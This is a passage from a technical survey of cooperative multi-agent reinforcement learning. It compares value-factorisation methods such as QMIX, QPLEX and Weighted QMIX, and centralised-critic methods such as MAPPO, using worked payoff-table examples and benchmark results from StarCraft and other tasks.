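| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
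| Average of all 14 battles | 31.4 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 19.1 |

QMIX outperforms VDN mainly in a few hard battles. The two perform about equally in several others, and independent Q-learning beats both in the battle with Zerglings and Banelings.

Rashid and colleagues found little evidence in StarCraft that QMIX's advantage comes from representing nonlinear combinations of utilities, as the two-step game suggests. When they plotted the trained mixing networks in two of the battles, the functions were close to linear at almost every step. A purely linear version with two layers performed nearly as well as the full method, while one with a single layer did worse on the harder battles. The two linear versions can represent exactly the same functions, so the second layer must help by making training easier. State information also mattered a great deal, and adding a state-dependent term to VDN's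 sum closed part of its gap with QMIX.

These results made QMIX a standard baseline, but they are now mainly of historical interest. COMA was the only actor-critic method in the main comparison, and newer actor-critic methods are much stronger. It is also unclear how much coordination the battles require.

### How the methods compare now

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods on tasks without opponents. The table covers four of them. QPLEX is a successor to QMIX that can in principle represent any values satisfying IGM. MAA2C and MAPPO are actor-critic methods with centralised critics, and MAPPO also limits how far each update can change a policy. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

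| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid | 3 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 grid | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Covering landmarks | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 |
| Covering landmarks | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
| Pressure plates | 4 | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 |
| Pressure plates | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |
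| Small warehouse | 4 | 0.00 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| Cooperative Pong | 2 | 199.6 | 197.8 | −0.3 | 13.2 |

In the foraging task, agents must gather around food and pick it up at the same moment. In the pressure-plate task, agents stand on plates to open doors for their teammates. The value-factorisation methods are competitive in small teams but fall behind with more agents. They easily outperform the other methods at Cooperative Pong, where two paddles keep a ball in play.

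Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value-factorisation methods tend to settle on poor policies as teams grow, but the evidence is mixed. The larger foraging team has to explore a larger grid, so team size may not be the cause. QMIX also won 97% of its StarCraft battles with ten Marines against eleven. In those battles, agents earn rewards throughout for the damage they do, while a foraging team may search for a long time before it earns anything.

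No method does well everywhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues found QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS the most consistent. CDS builds on QPLEX by encouraging agents to behave differently from one another while sharing useful experience. Amato, writing in September 2026, also ranks QPLEX among the best-performing CTDE methods, while VDN serves mostly as a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of factorisation method as a trade-off among expressiveness, stability and decentralised execution.

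The benchmark used default settings or those recommended by the methods' inventors, so careful tuning could change the ranking. Some results also varied widely between training runs. For example, QPLEX averaged 11.73 in the warehouse, with a margin of plus or minus 10.81.

QMIX and QPLEX also took longer to train in the foraging tasks, with averages of 8 hours for QMIX and 13 for QPLEX, compared with 1 for MAA2C and 2 for MAPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the large stores of past episodes that value-based methods replay. When the observations were images, however, QMIX took 40 hours and MAA2C took 95.

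The actor-critic methods did better than the value-based methods in many tasks, even though every method in a given task had the same number of environment steps and the value-based methods could replay old episodes. Replay has long been an argument for value-based methods because it should reduce the amount of new experience they need. If a project can collect only a limited number of steps, its designer should compare the methods at that number.

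Tasks that agents can finish only by helping each other remain very hard to learn. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) tested five multi-agent learning algorithms on grid worlds crossed by laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass, but it earns no direct reward for this. The whole team succeeded in up to 78.8% of attempts on new layouts that the agents could solve without helping each other, but in at most 0.4% on layouts that required help. The agents still collected rewards for reaching their own exits, so their average reward made them look more capable than they were.

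*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tested value-based and actor-critic methods on a problem in which agents choose among scattered jobs. If several agents choose the same job, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. Teams with nearly identical rewards differed substantially in how they coordinated. Penalising clashes over jobs changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on the task reward. A designer who expects to add agents later should therefore count clashes as well as reward.

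## When the learned values miss the best joint action

Neither VDN's sum of utilities nor QMIX's monotonic function can exactly represent a non-monotonic payoff, where the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what its teammates do. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested both methods on a one-step game with two agents and these payoffs:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
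|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A, which gives the team a reward of 8, but if only one agent plays A, the team receives −12. Neither VDN nor QMIX found the best joint action.

### Fitting a sum to the table

Suppose the agents try all nine joint actions equally often. The sum of utilities with the smallest squared error then gives each joint action its row average plus its column average, minus the average of the whole table. The row for A averages −5.33, the other two rows average −4, and the whole table averages −4.44. The columns have the same averages as the rows. The value for both playing A is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, and the full fit is:

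| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B or C |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| First agent plays B or C | −4.9 | −3.6 |

Both agents prefer B or C, so the team settles for 0.

This happens because each utility reflects how an action does on average against the partner's behaviour. If the partner plays A with probability p, playing A is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) and playing B is worth −12p. A is better only if p is above 3/8, and a partner that picks among three actions at random plays A only a third of the time. More generally, if matching earns g, acting alone loses c and holding back earns 0, the partner must match with probability above

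c / (g + 2c)

This threshold never reaches one half. If action C did not exist, a random partner would play A half the time, and the additive fit would rank A first for both agents, but its values would still be off by 8 in every cell. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-action table with errors of the same size and points out that no amount of data can correct them.

Once the agents prefer B, further training strengthens that preference. With an exploration rate of 0.05, each agent plays A in one step out of 60. Out of every 3,600 steps, on average, both agents play A together in one and only one agent plays it in 118. An agent that tries A therefore receives an average reward of −11.7, compared with −0.2 for B. Researchers use the term relative overgeneralisation for this problem, in which agents learn to avoid an action that is good only if their teammates match it.

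### Why monotonic mixing has the same trouble

In this game, A is better than B if the partner plays A (8 versus −12) but worse if the partner plays B (−12 versus 0), so no monotonic function can match the payoffs. *QPLEX* (2020) reports that QMIX, when trained on this table, valued the best joint action at −8, the average of the 8 and the four −12s.

For these exact numbers, the best monotonic fit picks the right joint action, although *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the table as one where it picks the wrong one. A monotonic function with 8 when both agents play A and −6 everywhere else picks the right joint action and has a total squared error of 288. The fit with −8 has an error of 320, and the one printed in the paper has an error of 400. QMIX's failure here must therefore come from the training process, which can get stuck in a fit that ranks A last.

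A small change to the payoffs makes their argument correct. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent plays B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

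If all joint actions count equally, the best monotonic fit has an error of 326 and leads both agents to play C, which gives a reward of 5. Any monotonic fit that ranks the joint action with a reward of 8 highest has an error of at least 410.

### Hunting in pairs

The predator-prey task puts the same kind of payoff into a longer game. Eight predators move around a grid with eight prey. At each step, a predator can move in one of four directions, stay still or choose "capture". Two predators that choose "capture" on the same prey at the same time earn the team 10, and a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty.

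With a penalty of 2, the formula above gives a threshold of 2/14, or about 0.14. A partner acting at random captures with probability 1/6, or about 0.17, so capturing looks slightly worthwhile early in training. With a penalty of 5, the threshold rises to 0.25, which is above the random partner's probability. This calculation covers only one step with two predators in position, but it is consistent with Tao and colleagues' results. At a penalty of 2, QMIX failed when exploration decreased over the usual 50,000 steps, but learned to capture when exploration decreased over a million steps or stayed constant. At a penalty of 5, neither change helped.

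Rashid and colleagues found that two actor-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC, also failed when the penalty was 2. Tao and colleagues report the same weakness in MAPPO when penalties are large, so switching from value factorisation to an actor-critic method does not necessarily solve the problem.

### QTRAN: relaxing the fit

QTRAN trains an unrestricted network to estimate the joint action-value, Q_jt, and no longer requires the utilities to reproduce it. Let ā be the joint action made up of each agent's highest-utility action. The utilities only have to satisfy two conditions:

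Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(h) = Q_jt(h, a) if a = ā

Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(h) ≥ Q_jt(h, a) for every other a

The term V(h) corrects for the difference between the information available to the separate agents and the information available to the joint network. These conditions guarantee that ā is the best joint action, because Q_jt for any joint action is at most its sum plus V(h), ā has the highest sum, and Q_jt for ā equals that sum plus V(h).

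In the original table, both agents can give A a utility of 4 and B and C a utility of 0, with V = 0. The utilities then sum to 8 if both agents play A, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The 4 is far above the true value of −12, but the conditions allow overestimates for any joint action the agents do not choose.

However, QTRAN enforces the conditions only through penalties in its loss. One penalty applies when the two sides differ at ā, and another when the sum is too low elsewhere. Training has to balance these penalties against the usual temporal-difference error, so the conditions may not hold exactly. Amato notes that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN. He also corrects a common misreading of the proofs, which show that QTRAN satisfies IGM but not that it can represent every function that does.

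### Weighted QMIX: caring less about poor joint actions

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic function but gives the errors on some joint actions less weight. In Tao and colleagues' table, if every joint action except the best gets a weight of 0.1, the error of the fit that ranks the 8 highest falls from 410 to 41, because all of that error comes from the other joint actions. Any monotonic fit that leads both agents to play C now has an error of at least 80, so the agents choose A.

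Giving the best joint action more weight would require searching all joint actions to find it. Rashid and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this search. The optimistic version gives full weight to any joint action that Q_tot currently undervalues, since it might be the best. The central version gives full weight to the agents' current choice and to any joint action that seems better. In both versions, a second, unrestricted network estimates the joint values used as training targets, and the monotonic function is used to select the best next action.

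Both versions solved predator-prey at a penalty of 2, faster than QTRAN did. They also coped with long exploration better than QMIX did in two easier StarCraft battles. But the second network adds complexity and sometimes harms performance. In a hard battle called "corridor", both versions failed, while QMIX with extended exploration won some games. Changing the second network's design improved the results considerably.

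Rashid and colleagues prove that their weightings recover the best joint action, but the proof assumes that every agent sees the full state. Baisero, Liu and colleagues point out in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the theory does not apply to Dec-POMDPs.

### QPLEX: separating value from advantage

QPLEX splits each agent's utility into a value, V_i, which is its highest utility at the current history, and an advantage, A_i, which is how far the chosen action falls below that. The advantage is 0 for the agent's best action and never positive. Leaving out some extra scaling, the joint action-value is

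Q_tot(h, a) = V(h) + Σ_i λ_i(h, a) · A_i(h_i, a_i)

Each weight λ_i is positive and can differ for every joint action. Q_tot falls whenever an agent departs from its best action, but the weights can make the drop as large or small as needed to match the payoffs.

For the original table, let V be 8 and give each agent an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If one agent chooses B or C, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. These values match every payoff in the table exactly. In *QPLEX*'s own experiment, the learned values were within about 0.2 of the payoffs.

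Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX failed at predator-prey with a penalty of 2, even though it can represent the correct values for that task. They suggested that some value functions are hard to learn even when a method can represent them.

### Why representing the best joint action does not ensure reaching it

Tao and colleagues explain this difficulty by following the greedy joint action, which combines each agent's highest-utility action. It affects the training loss, for instance by determining which joint actions the agents sample most often and which ones central weighting favours. When the greedy joint action changes, the loss changes abruptly.

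They therefore model training as a dynamical system. At each step, they hold the greedy joint action fixed, minimise the resulting loss, and check which joint action is now greedy. A joint action is a stable point if this process can start there and stay there. It is strongly stable if every solution with the lowest loss keeps it greedy, and weakly stable if only some do. A method is sure to end at the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other is even weakly stable. Earlier analyses mostly examined what happens once the agents have found the best joint action.

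**Weighted QMIX** can fail even then, because a monotonic function may be flat and give several joint actions the same highest value. A small table shows how:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 4 | 3 |
| First agent plays B | −12 | 3 |

Suppose the 4 has weight 1 and the other payoffs have weight α. If the second agent's utilities favour A, the function minimises its error in the bottom row by giving the −12 and the 3 the same value, which leaves an error of 112.5α. If they favour B, the function only has to give the same value to the 4 and the 3 beside it, and the error is less than α. The second agent therefore plays B however small α is, and the team gets 3.

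**QPLEX** can remain at a poor joint action. In the original 3×3 table, suppose both agents currently prefer B. Q_tot must then be at least as high for both playing B as for both playing A, so the closest fit to their payoffs of 0 and 8 values each at 4. The weights for both playing A fall to zero, and the remaining payoffs fit exactly. The error on the payoff of 8 no longer changes either agent's utility for A, because its gradient is multiplied by those zero weights. Training stops with the team earning 0. Tao and colleagues give examples with two such poor stable points, including one in which QMIX easily finds the best joint action.

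**ResQ**, a method from 2022, adds a zero or negative correction to a monotonic function, except at the greedy joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that the best joint action is ResQ's only stable point, but always a weakly stable one. In the original table, the monotonic part can be 9 where the first agent plays B and the second plays C, and 8 everywhere else. Corrections of −20, −8 and −9 then reproduce every payoff. But the agents act on the monotonic part, so they choose B and C and get 0 instead of 8. In predator-prey, ResQ's performance fluctuated widely.

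### Filtering out inferior actions in rounds

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation, does not try to find the best joint action in one attempt. It fits a monotonic function, records the greedy joint action, and then fits another function to the improvement over it:

target in round k = max( Q_jt(h, a) − Q_jt(h, ā_{k−1}), 0 )

Here ā_{k−1} is the previous round's greedy joint action. In the paper's 3×3 table, the agents both settle on C in the first round, which yields 5. In the second round, the target is 3 when both play A and 0 for every other joint action. A monotonic function can represent this exactly, so the agents switch to A. In the third round, every target is 0 and the method stops, because no joint action improves on the 8 they get when both play A.

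Every joint action no better than the previous choice gets the lowest possible target. Tao and colleagues prove that none of these actions is a stable point if the monotonic fit is exact and exploration is rare and coordinated, with all agents acting at random in the same steps. Under these conditions, each round therefore improves on the last until the agents reach the best joint action.

They tested the method on randomly generated one-step games in which the team earns a positive reward only if all agents pick matching actions. With three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions earn a positive reward. The new method always found the best one, while QMIX ended near the smallest positive reward and QTRAN and Weighted QMIX fell in between. With five agents, 5 of 3,125 joint actions earn a positive reward. The new method still usually found the best, but the others rarely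 found any of them. With five agents and eight actions each, the share falls to 8 of 32,768, and the new method often failed too. In predator-prey with a penalty of 5, it outperformed the other methods, whose agents mostly stopped trying to capture prey.

The next table counts the StarCraft battles in which each method had the best or worst final win rate, including ties within 0.05. NA²Q is a newer monotonic method.

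| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round factorisation | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

The monotonic methods do well here because one agent's mistake seldom reduces the team's reward by much. In a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, 750 of the 1,000 available points come from damage, and each agent contributes to that damage a little at a time.

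The new method has an important advantage in this comparison because it uses information that agents in a Dec-POMDP don't have when they act. In every round after the first, each agent receives the joint action chosen in the previous round, and a network that uses all the agents' histories decides when to stop. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be seen as several rounds of communication, and they attribute its small gains in StarCraft to what agents learn about their teammates' intentions. The method also takes more computation, since each round evaluates both the utilities and the joint value. But most decisions need few rounds, and the third round supplied only about 5% of final actions in predator-prey and StarCraft.

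### Completing a factorisation, or dropping the constraint

Baisero and colleagues looked for the simplest form that can represent every function satisfying IGM. Their method, QFIX, starts with an incomplete factorisation such as VDN or QMIX and adds a small network:

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · A(h, a) + b(h)

A is the joint advantage under the original factorisation, w is any positive weight, and b is the value of the best joint action. This is enough because a single weight can replace the separate λ_i, as the worked example for QPLEX shows. In StarCraft battles with five units a side, the mixing network for the VDN version has about 20,000 parameters, compared with 38,000 for QMIX and 135,000 for QPLEX.

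Baisero and colleagues tested an additive variant on nine types of StarCraft battle, with five runs each. The variant improved on both VDN and QMIX, slightly outperformed QPLEX overall, and avoided the sudden drops that QPLEX showed in two of the battle types. In the cooking game Overcooked, the version built on QMIX did best.

The additive variant does not send gradients through the advantage term, a detail borrowed from QPLEX's code. Baisero and colleagues found that this helps considerably but say the reason is not fully understood. The stalled 3×3 example suggests that it may help by letting the error raise the utilities for A directly, when a zero weight would otherwise block it. It cannot be a complete remedy, because QPLEX also does this and still fails at predator-prey.

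*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes QMIX's constraint altogether. Trained on the original table with 12 in place of 8, using mostly greedy play with some random actions, the unconstrained version learned every payoff and chose the 12, while ordinary QMIX chose a joint action that pays 0. The unconstrained version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in three StarCraft battles and three football tasks, but there it had an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, which may account for part of the gain.

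Without the constraint, the agents' separate choices may not maximise Q_tot during training. Training targets therefore use the next joint action the agents actually took rather than the supposed best one. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that training escapes any perfect fit that violates IGM, because such fits are unstable saddle points. The proof cannot be right as stated. Their loss is a weighted sum of squares, so a perfect fit has zero loss, and no nearby point can have a lower one. The experiments are encouraging, but the method has no sound guarantee yet.

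### Following a best joint action that moves

Even in a fixed task, the joint action that looks best can change during training, because its value depends on how well the team plays afterwards. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) illustrate this with a 3×3 game in which matching on A, B or C earns 8, 7 or 6. After training, they changed these rewards to 6, 7 and 8. QMIX failed both before and after the change. Weighted QMIX also failed to switch to C, because it had not retained the other good options.

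Their method, S2Q, trains several monotonic functions in sequence. The first is trained to find the best joint action. Each later function has the same targets, except that training lowers the values of the joint actions already found, so the second function identifies the second-best joint action, and so on. In the game above, three functions track A, B and C, so the team can switch to C soon after it becomes the best.

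During training, the agents choose one of the functions at random, favouring those whose joint actions have higher estimated values, and then act on it with some further exploration. They must communicate to choose the same function. After training, each agent uses only the first function and its own history.

The table shows average win rates across six hard StarCraft battles.

| Version | Win rate |
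|---|---|
| S2Q with three functions | 73.4% |
| Agents always act on the first function | 55.2% |
| Agents choose a function together, but with equal probabilities | 48.1% |
| Each agent chooses a function separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

Most of the benefit of recording alternatives therefore disappears if the agents do not try them together. This is consistent with the original table, since separate exploration almost always produces a lone A. In a battle between six Hydralisks and eight Zealots, Jo and colleagues saw the agents begin by moving away to survive, while the method retained attack as their second choice. Attacking later became the preferred action, and the win rate rose. Adding a fourth function made the results in this battle worse, possibly because it added too much variation to training.

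### Choosing a method from the payoff

A designer can start by writing out the payoffs for one typical step where the agents have to coordinate. If each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same whatever its teammates do, QMIX's form is sufficient, and VDN may be too.

If the ranking changes, the next step is to work out how well the best action does against a partner that acts at random. Tao and colleagues give the example of two agents choosing which of three enemies to shoot. The payoff is non-monotonic because shooting the same enemy is better than splitting up. QMIX can still learn to target the weakest enemy, because it is the best target on average as well as the best one to agree on. For payoffs with a penalty for acting alone, the same check is whether a random partner joins in with a probability above c / (g + 2c). If so, slower decay of exploration may be all that QMIX needs.

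When random play is not enough, the choice of method depends on what the agents can share. Multi-round factorisation has the best results under heavy penalties, but it suits only teams that can communicate at every step. If the agents can communicate only during training, S2Q's coordinated exploration is worth trying, although Jo and colleagues' main tests were in StarCraft and football, not in tasks with a penalty for acting alone. Weighted QMIX is a reasonable option for moderate penalties. Completing the factorisation with QFIX adds little to the model's size, but does not by itself make the agents try the right actions together.

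Before training on the full task, the designer should run the method on the small payoff table many times, with different starting values and the exploration schedule planned for the full task. QPLEX can represent the 3×3 table perfectly and still end with a payoff of either 8 or 0 depending on the starting values, so one successful run is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

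## Choosing what training may see that the agents will not

Most value-factorisation methods, including QMIX, use the true state during training. But the best action given the state can be a bad choice for agents that must act on their own histories alone.

In Dec-Tiger, an expert that knows where the tiger is should open the other door immediately, for a reward of 20. Suppose a designer trains two agents to copy this expert. At the first step, the expert opens each door half the time, but the agents have not yet heard anything that indicates which one to open. Each agent therefore learns to open a door at random, and the team's average reward is −57.5. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that researchers tried this kind of imitation early on and that it is known to produce suboptimal policies.

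Values that depend only on the state cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the algorithm learns one value for each position of the tiger. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the value stays the same, and the only effect the algorithm records is the reward of −2. A value that depends on the joint history changes with what the agents hear. Under the best three-step policy, it starts at 5.19, then rises to 13.34 if both agents first hear the same sound and falls to −10.78 if they hear different ones.

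### Averaging over the possible states

Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory behind QMIX and QPLEX uses values of joint histories, while the code also uses the state. They restate the IGM condition for values that depend on both:

argmax_a E_{s|h} [ Q(h, s, a) ] = ( argmax_a₁ Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax_aₙ Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

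E_{s|h} is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the joint history. The algorithm has to average first and then pick the best joint action. Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger have one step left and have heard nothing. Opening the right door together is worth 20 if the tiger is on the left and −50 if it is on the right, which averages to −15. Opening the left door together has the same average. Listening is worth −2 in both states, so it has the highest average even though it is not the best joint action in either state.

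QMIX satisfies this condition because the state affects the mixing weights but not the agents' utilities. The weights are never negative, so in every state Q_tot is highest when each agent takes its highest-utility action. That joint action is the same in every state, so it is also best on average over the states, whatever their probabilities. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state adds no bias to QMIX beyond what a version without the state would have.

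This proof does not guarantee that Q_tot is accurate. In the example, QMIX must rank the same joint action highest wherever the tiger is, so it cannot represent the true rewards.

The same argument applies to QPLEX, whose weights are positive in every state, but not to Weighted QMIX. Weighted QMIX has a second, unrestricted network that influences what the agents learn and can rank different joint actions highest in different states. Marchesini and colleagues knew of no proof for Weighted QMIX that doesn't assume every agent sees the state.

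QPLEX has a different problem. In theory its weights depend on the joint history, which lets it represent every function that satisfies IGM, but the usual code computes them from the state. The value of the agents' preferred joint action is then a sum with one term per agent, each depending only on the state and that agent's own history.

Suppose the tiger is on the left, each agent has heard one sound, and both prefer to listen again. In such a sum, the value when both heard "left" plus the value when both heard "right" must equal the total of the values for the two cases in which they heard different sounds. Under the best three-step policy, the first total is 14.70 − 30.33 = −15.63 and the second is 2 × (−10.78) = −21.56, so this version of QPLEX cannot represent these values.

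Marchesini and colleagues designed DuelMIX to remove this limit. Each agent's network learns a value and a set of advantages separately. The team's value combines the agents' values using weights that depend on the joint history and the state. These weights can be negative because the team's value is the same for every joint action, so it cannot affect the agents' choices.

The paper gives a proof that DuelMIX can represent every function that satisfies the condition, but the proof has a gap. It uses advantage weights that vary with an agent's history, while DuelMIX's advantage weights depend only on the state and the joint action.

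DuelMIX still earned the highest return in most of seven battles in SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark. In a box-pushing task where each agent sees only the cell in front of it, agents trained with earlier methods delivered one small box, while DuelMIX's agents delivered small boxes at the same time. They did not learn to push the large box together, which would have earned a reward of 100, compared with 10 for a small one.

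### Replacing the state with noise

To find out how much the state helps, Marchesini and colleagues replaced it in the mixing networks with random numbers or with zeros. A vector of zeros carries no information, so the weights that depend only on this input stay the same at every step. The table shows average returns, and a return of 20 means the team defeats every enemy.

| Method | Battle | True state | Random numbers | Zeros |
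|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots | 15.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| QMIX, retuned | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots | 15.8 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| QPLEX | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| QPLEX, retuned | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots | 16.2 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| DuelMIX | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots | 19.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| QMIX | 7 Stalkers and 7 Zealots | 16.7 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| QPLEX | 7 Stalkers and 7 Zealots | 16.3 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
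| DuelMIX | 7 Stalkers and 7 Zealots | 19.1 | 17.5 | 17.9 |

The first comparison favoured the state because the researchers had chosen the training settings for the versions that use it. When they searched for settings that suited the other inputs, most of QMIX's gap disappeared and QPLEX did better without the state. But they report this retuning for only one battle. In the battle with seven of each unit, and in a third battle not shown here, all three methods scored higher with the state. The state probably helps in some battles, though by less than a comparison without retuning suggests.

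### Training policies with a central critic

Actor-critic methods can give the extra information to a central critic, which estimates how much reward the team can expect under the current joint policy. Agent i's policy π_i(a_i | h_i) gives the probability of each action at its own history, and each update moves the policy in this direction:

E [ Q(h, a) · ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ]

Following the gradient ∇ log π_i makes the chosen action more probable, and the critic's value Q(h, a) scales the update. Most methods replace Q with the advantage, estimated as r + γV(h′) − V(h). The update then makes an action more probable if its outcome was better than the critic's estimate V(h), and less probable if it was worse.

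Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, is the most widely used method of this kind, according to Amato. Its limit on policy changes works as follows. Let ρ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by its old probability, and let A be the advantage. MAPPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action had probability 0.5. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.6 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 brings none either.

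Independent PPO uses the same rule, but computes each agent's advantage from that agent's own history. The agents usually share one policy network and one critic. Amato reports that the two methods typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. A version of MAPPO in which researchers hand-picked only task-relevant inputs for the critic could beat both.

### Bias and variance

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of critic. Its theory assumes that each critic has learned the correct values for its inputs.

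| Critic's input | Are the policy updates right on average? | Variance of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | Yes | Lowest |
| Joint history | Yes | The same or higher |
| Joint history and state | Yes | The same or higher again |
| State only | Not in general | At least as high as with the joint history, if the state values are unbiased |

A joint-history critic is no better on average than an individual one, because both give the same expected policy update. When an agent updates its policy at a given history, its partner's history and action vary from episode to episode, and the updates average over them. An individual critic's value already includes this average.

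A central critic therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem from the previous section. In the table with payoffs of 8 and −12, it can learn that matching on A earns 8. But when the partner acts at random, the critic's values still average −5.33 for A and −4 for B. Lyu and colleagues confirmed this with a similar game in which the best joint action earns 11 and some mismatches lose 30. Teams with either critic ended up earning 5, while a single controller choosing both actions learned the joint action that earns 11.

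The central critic also makes the updates noisier. In another of their games, one agent chooses cereal and its partner picks milk or vodka at random, for a reward of 3 with milk or 0 with vodka. An individual critic values cereal at 1.5 every time, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the partner's choice. The agent therefore needs more samples to learn the same thing with a central critic.

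A state critic can be wrong on average. Lyu and colleagues calculate an example in a version of Dec-Tiger that ends when an agent opens a door. Each agent listens twice, then opens the door opposite the one where it heard the tiger more often, choosing at random if there is a tie. The true value of listening at the first step is −16.175, made up of −4 for listening twice and −12.175 for the last step. The state critic's value is −18.175. The critic receives only the tiger's position, so it cannot distinguish the first listen from the second. Because the team listens on two of its three steps, the critic gives every listen a two-thirds chance of being followed by another. That implies three listens on average, so the critic's value includes −6 for listening instead of −4.

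The error is much larger once both agents have heard "left" twice. Listening once more and then opening the right door is worth 17.93, but the state critic still gives −18.175. The paper gives 19.93 instead of 17.93 because it leaves out the −2 for listening.

Adding the joint history to the state removes this bias. The averages over states then equal the correct joint-history values, as in the modified IGM condition. The updates become noisier because the critic's value also varies with a state the agent cannot see.

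### Why the state can still help

In practice a critic has to learn its values, and some inputs make this easier. A history contains a lot of irrelevant detail, while the state is usually compact. Lyu and colleagues found that critics given both the history and the state often did best in harder tasks, even though they have the highest variance in theory. Amato writes that the exact reason is still unclear.

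Lambrechts and colleagues offer a partial explanation for single agents. An agent's memory may be the same after different histories. For example, an agent in Dec-Tiger that remembers only the last sound it heard cannot tell "left, left" from "right, left". The memory then lacks information needed to predict what happens next, and temporal-difference learning can converge to the wrong values. The state and the memory together contain all of that information, so a critic that receives both avoids this error. The proof covers critics that are linear in their input features, so it may not apply to teams with neural networks.

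The critic may not need the whole state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that the updates remain unbiased when the critic receives any extra signal that depends on the state. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. To identify useful signals, they propose measuring statistical dependence before training or checking afterwards whether the signal improved the critic's predictions. This could help a designer whose simulator or test site records only part of the state.

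### Where each critic did well

Lyu and colleagues compared individual and joint-history critics on a wide range of tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. The two performed about equally in most tasks. But in Dec-Tiger, teams with a joint-history critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, which is worth −15 on average. Teams with individual critics did better. The researchers attribute the difference to variance, because noisy updates keep changing each agent's policy, which makes it harder for both agents to learn to open the correct door together. In a task where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the joint-history critic fell further behind when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

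State critics did best in most of the StarCraft battles. Units there can see their surroundings, and distant units seldom affect what they should do, so the agents lose little by forgetting the past. A state critic also did best in a task where two agents push a box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or a distant one for 100. Teams trained with the other critics settled for the nearby target. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the state critic's errors happened to push its team away from that choice, but designers can't rely on such errors to help.

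The critic with both inputs had a clear advantage in a predator-and-prey task, especially late in training. But in a version of the Recycling problem, none of the teams, whichever critic they trained with, learned to collect the large cans, which require both robots to act together.

### Choosing the inputs and recognising a bad choice

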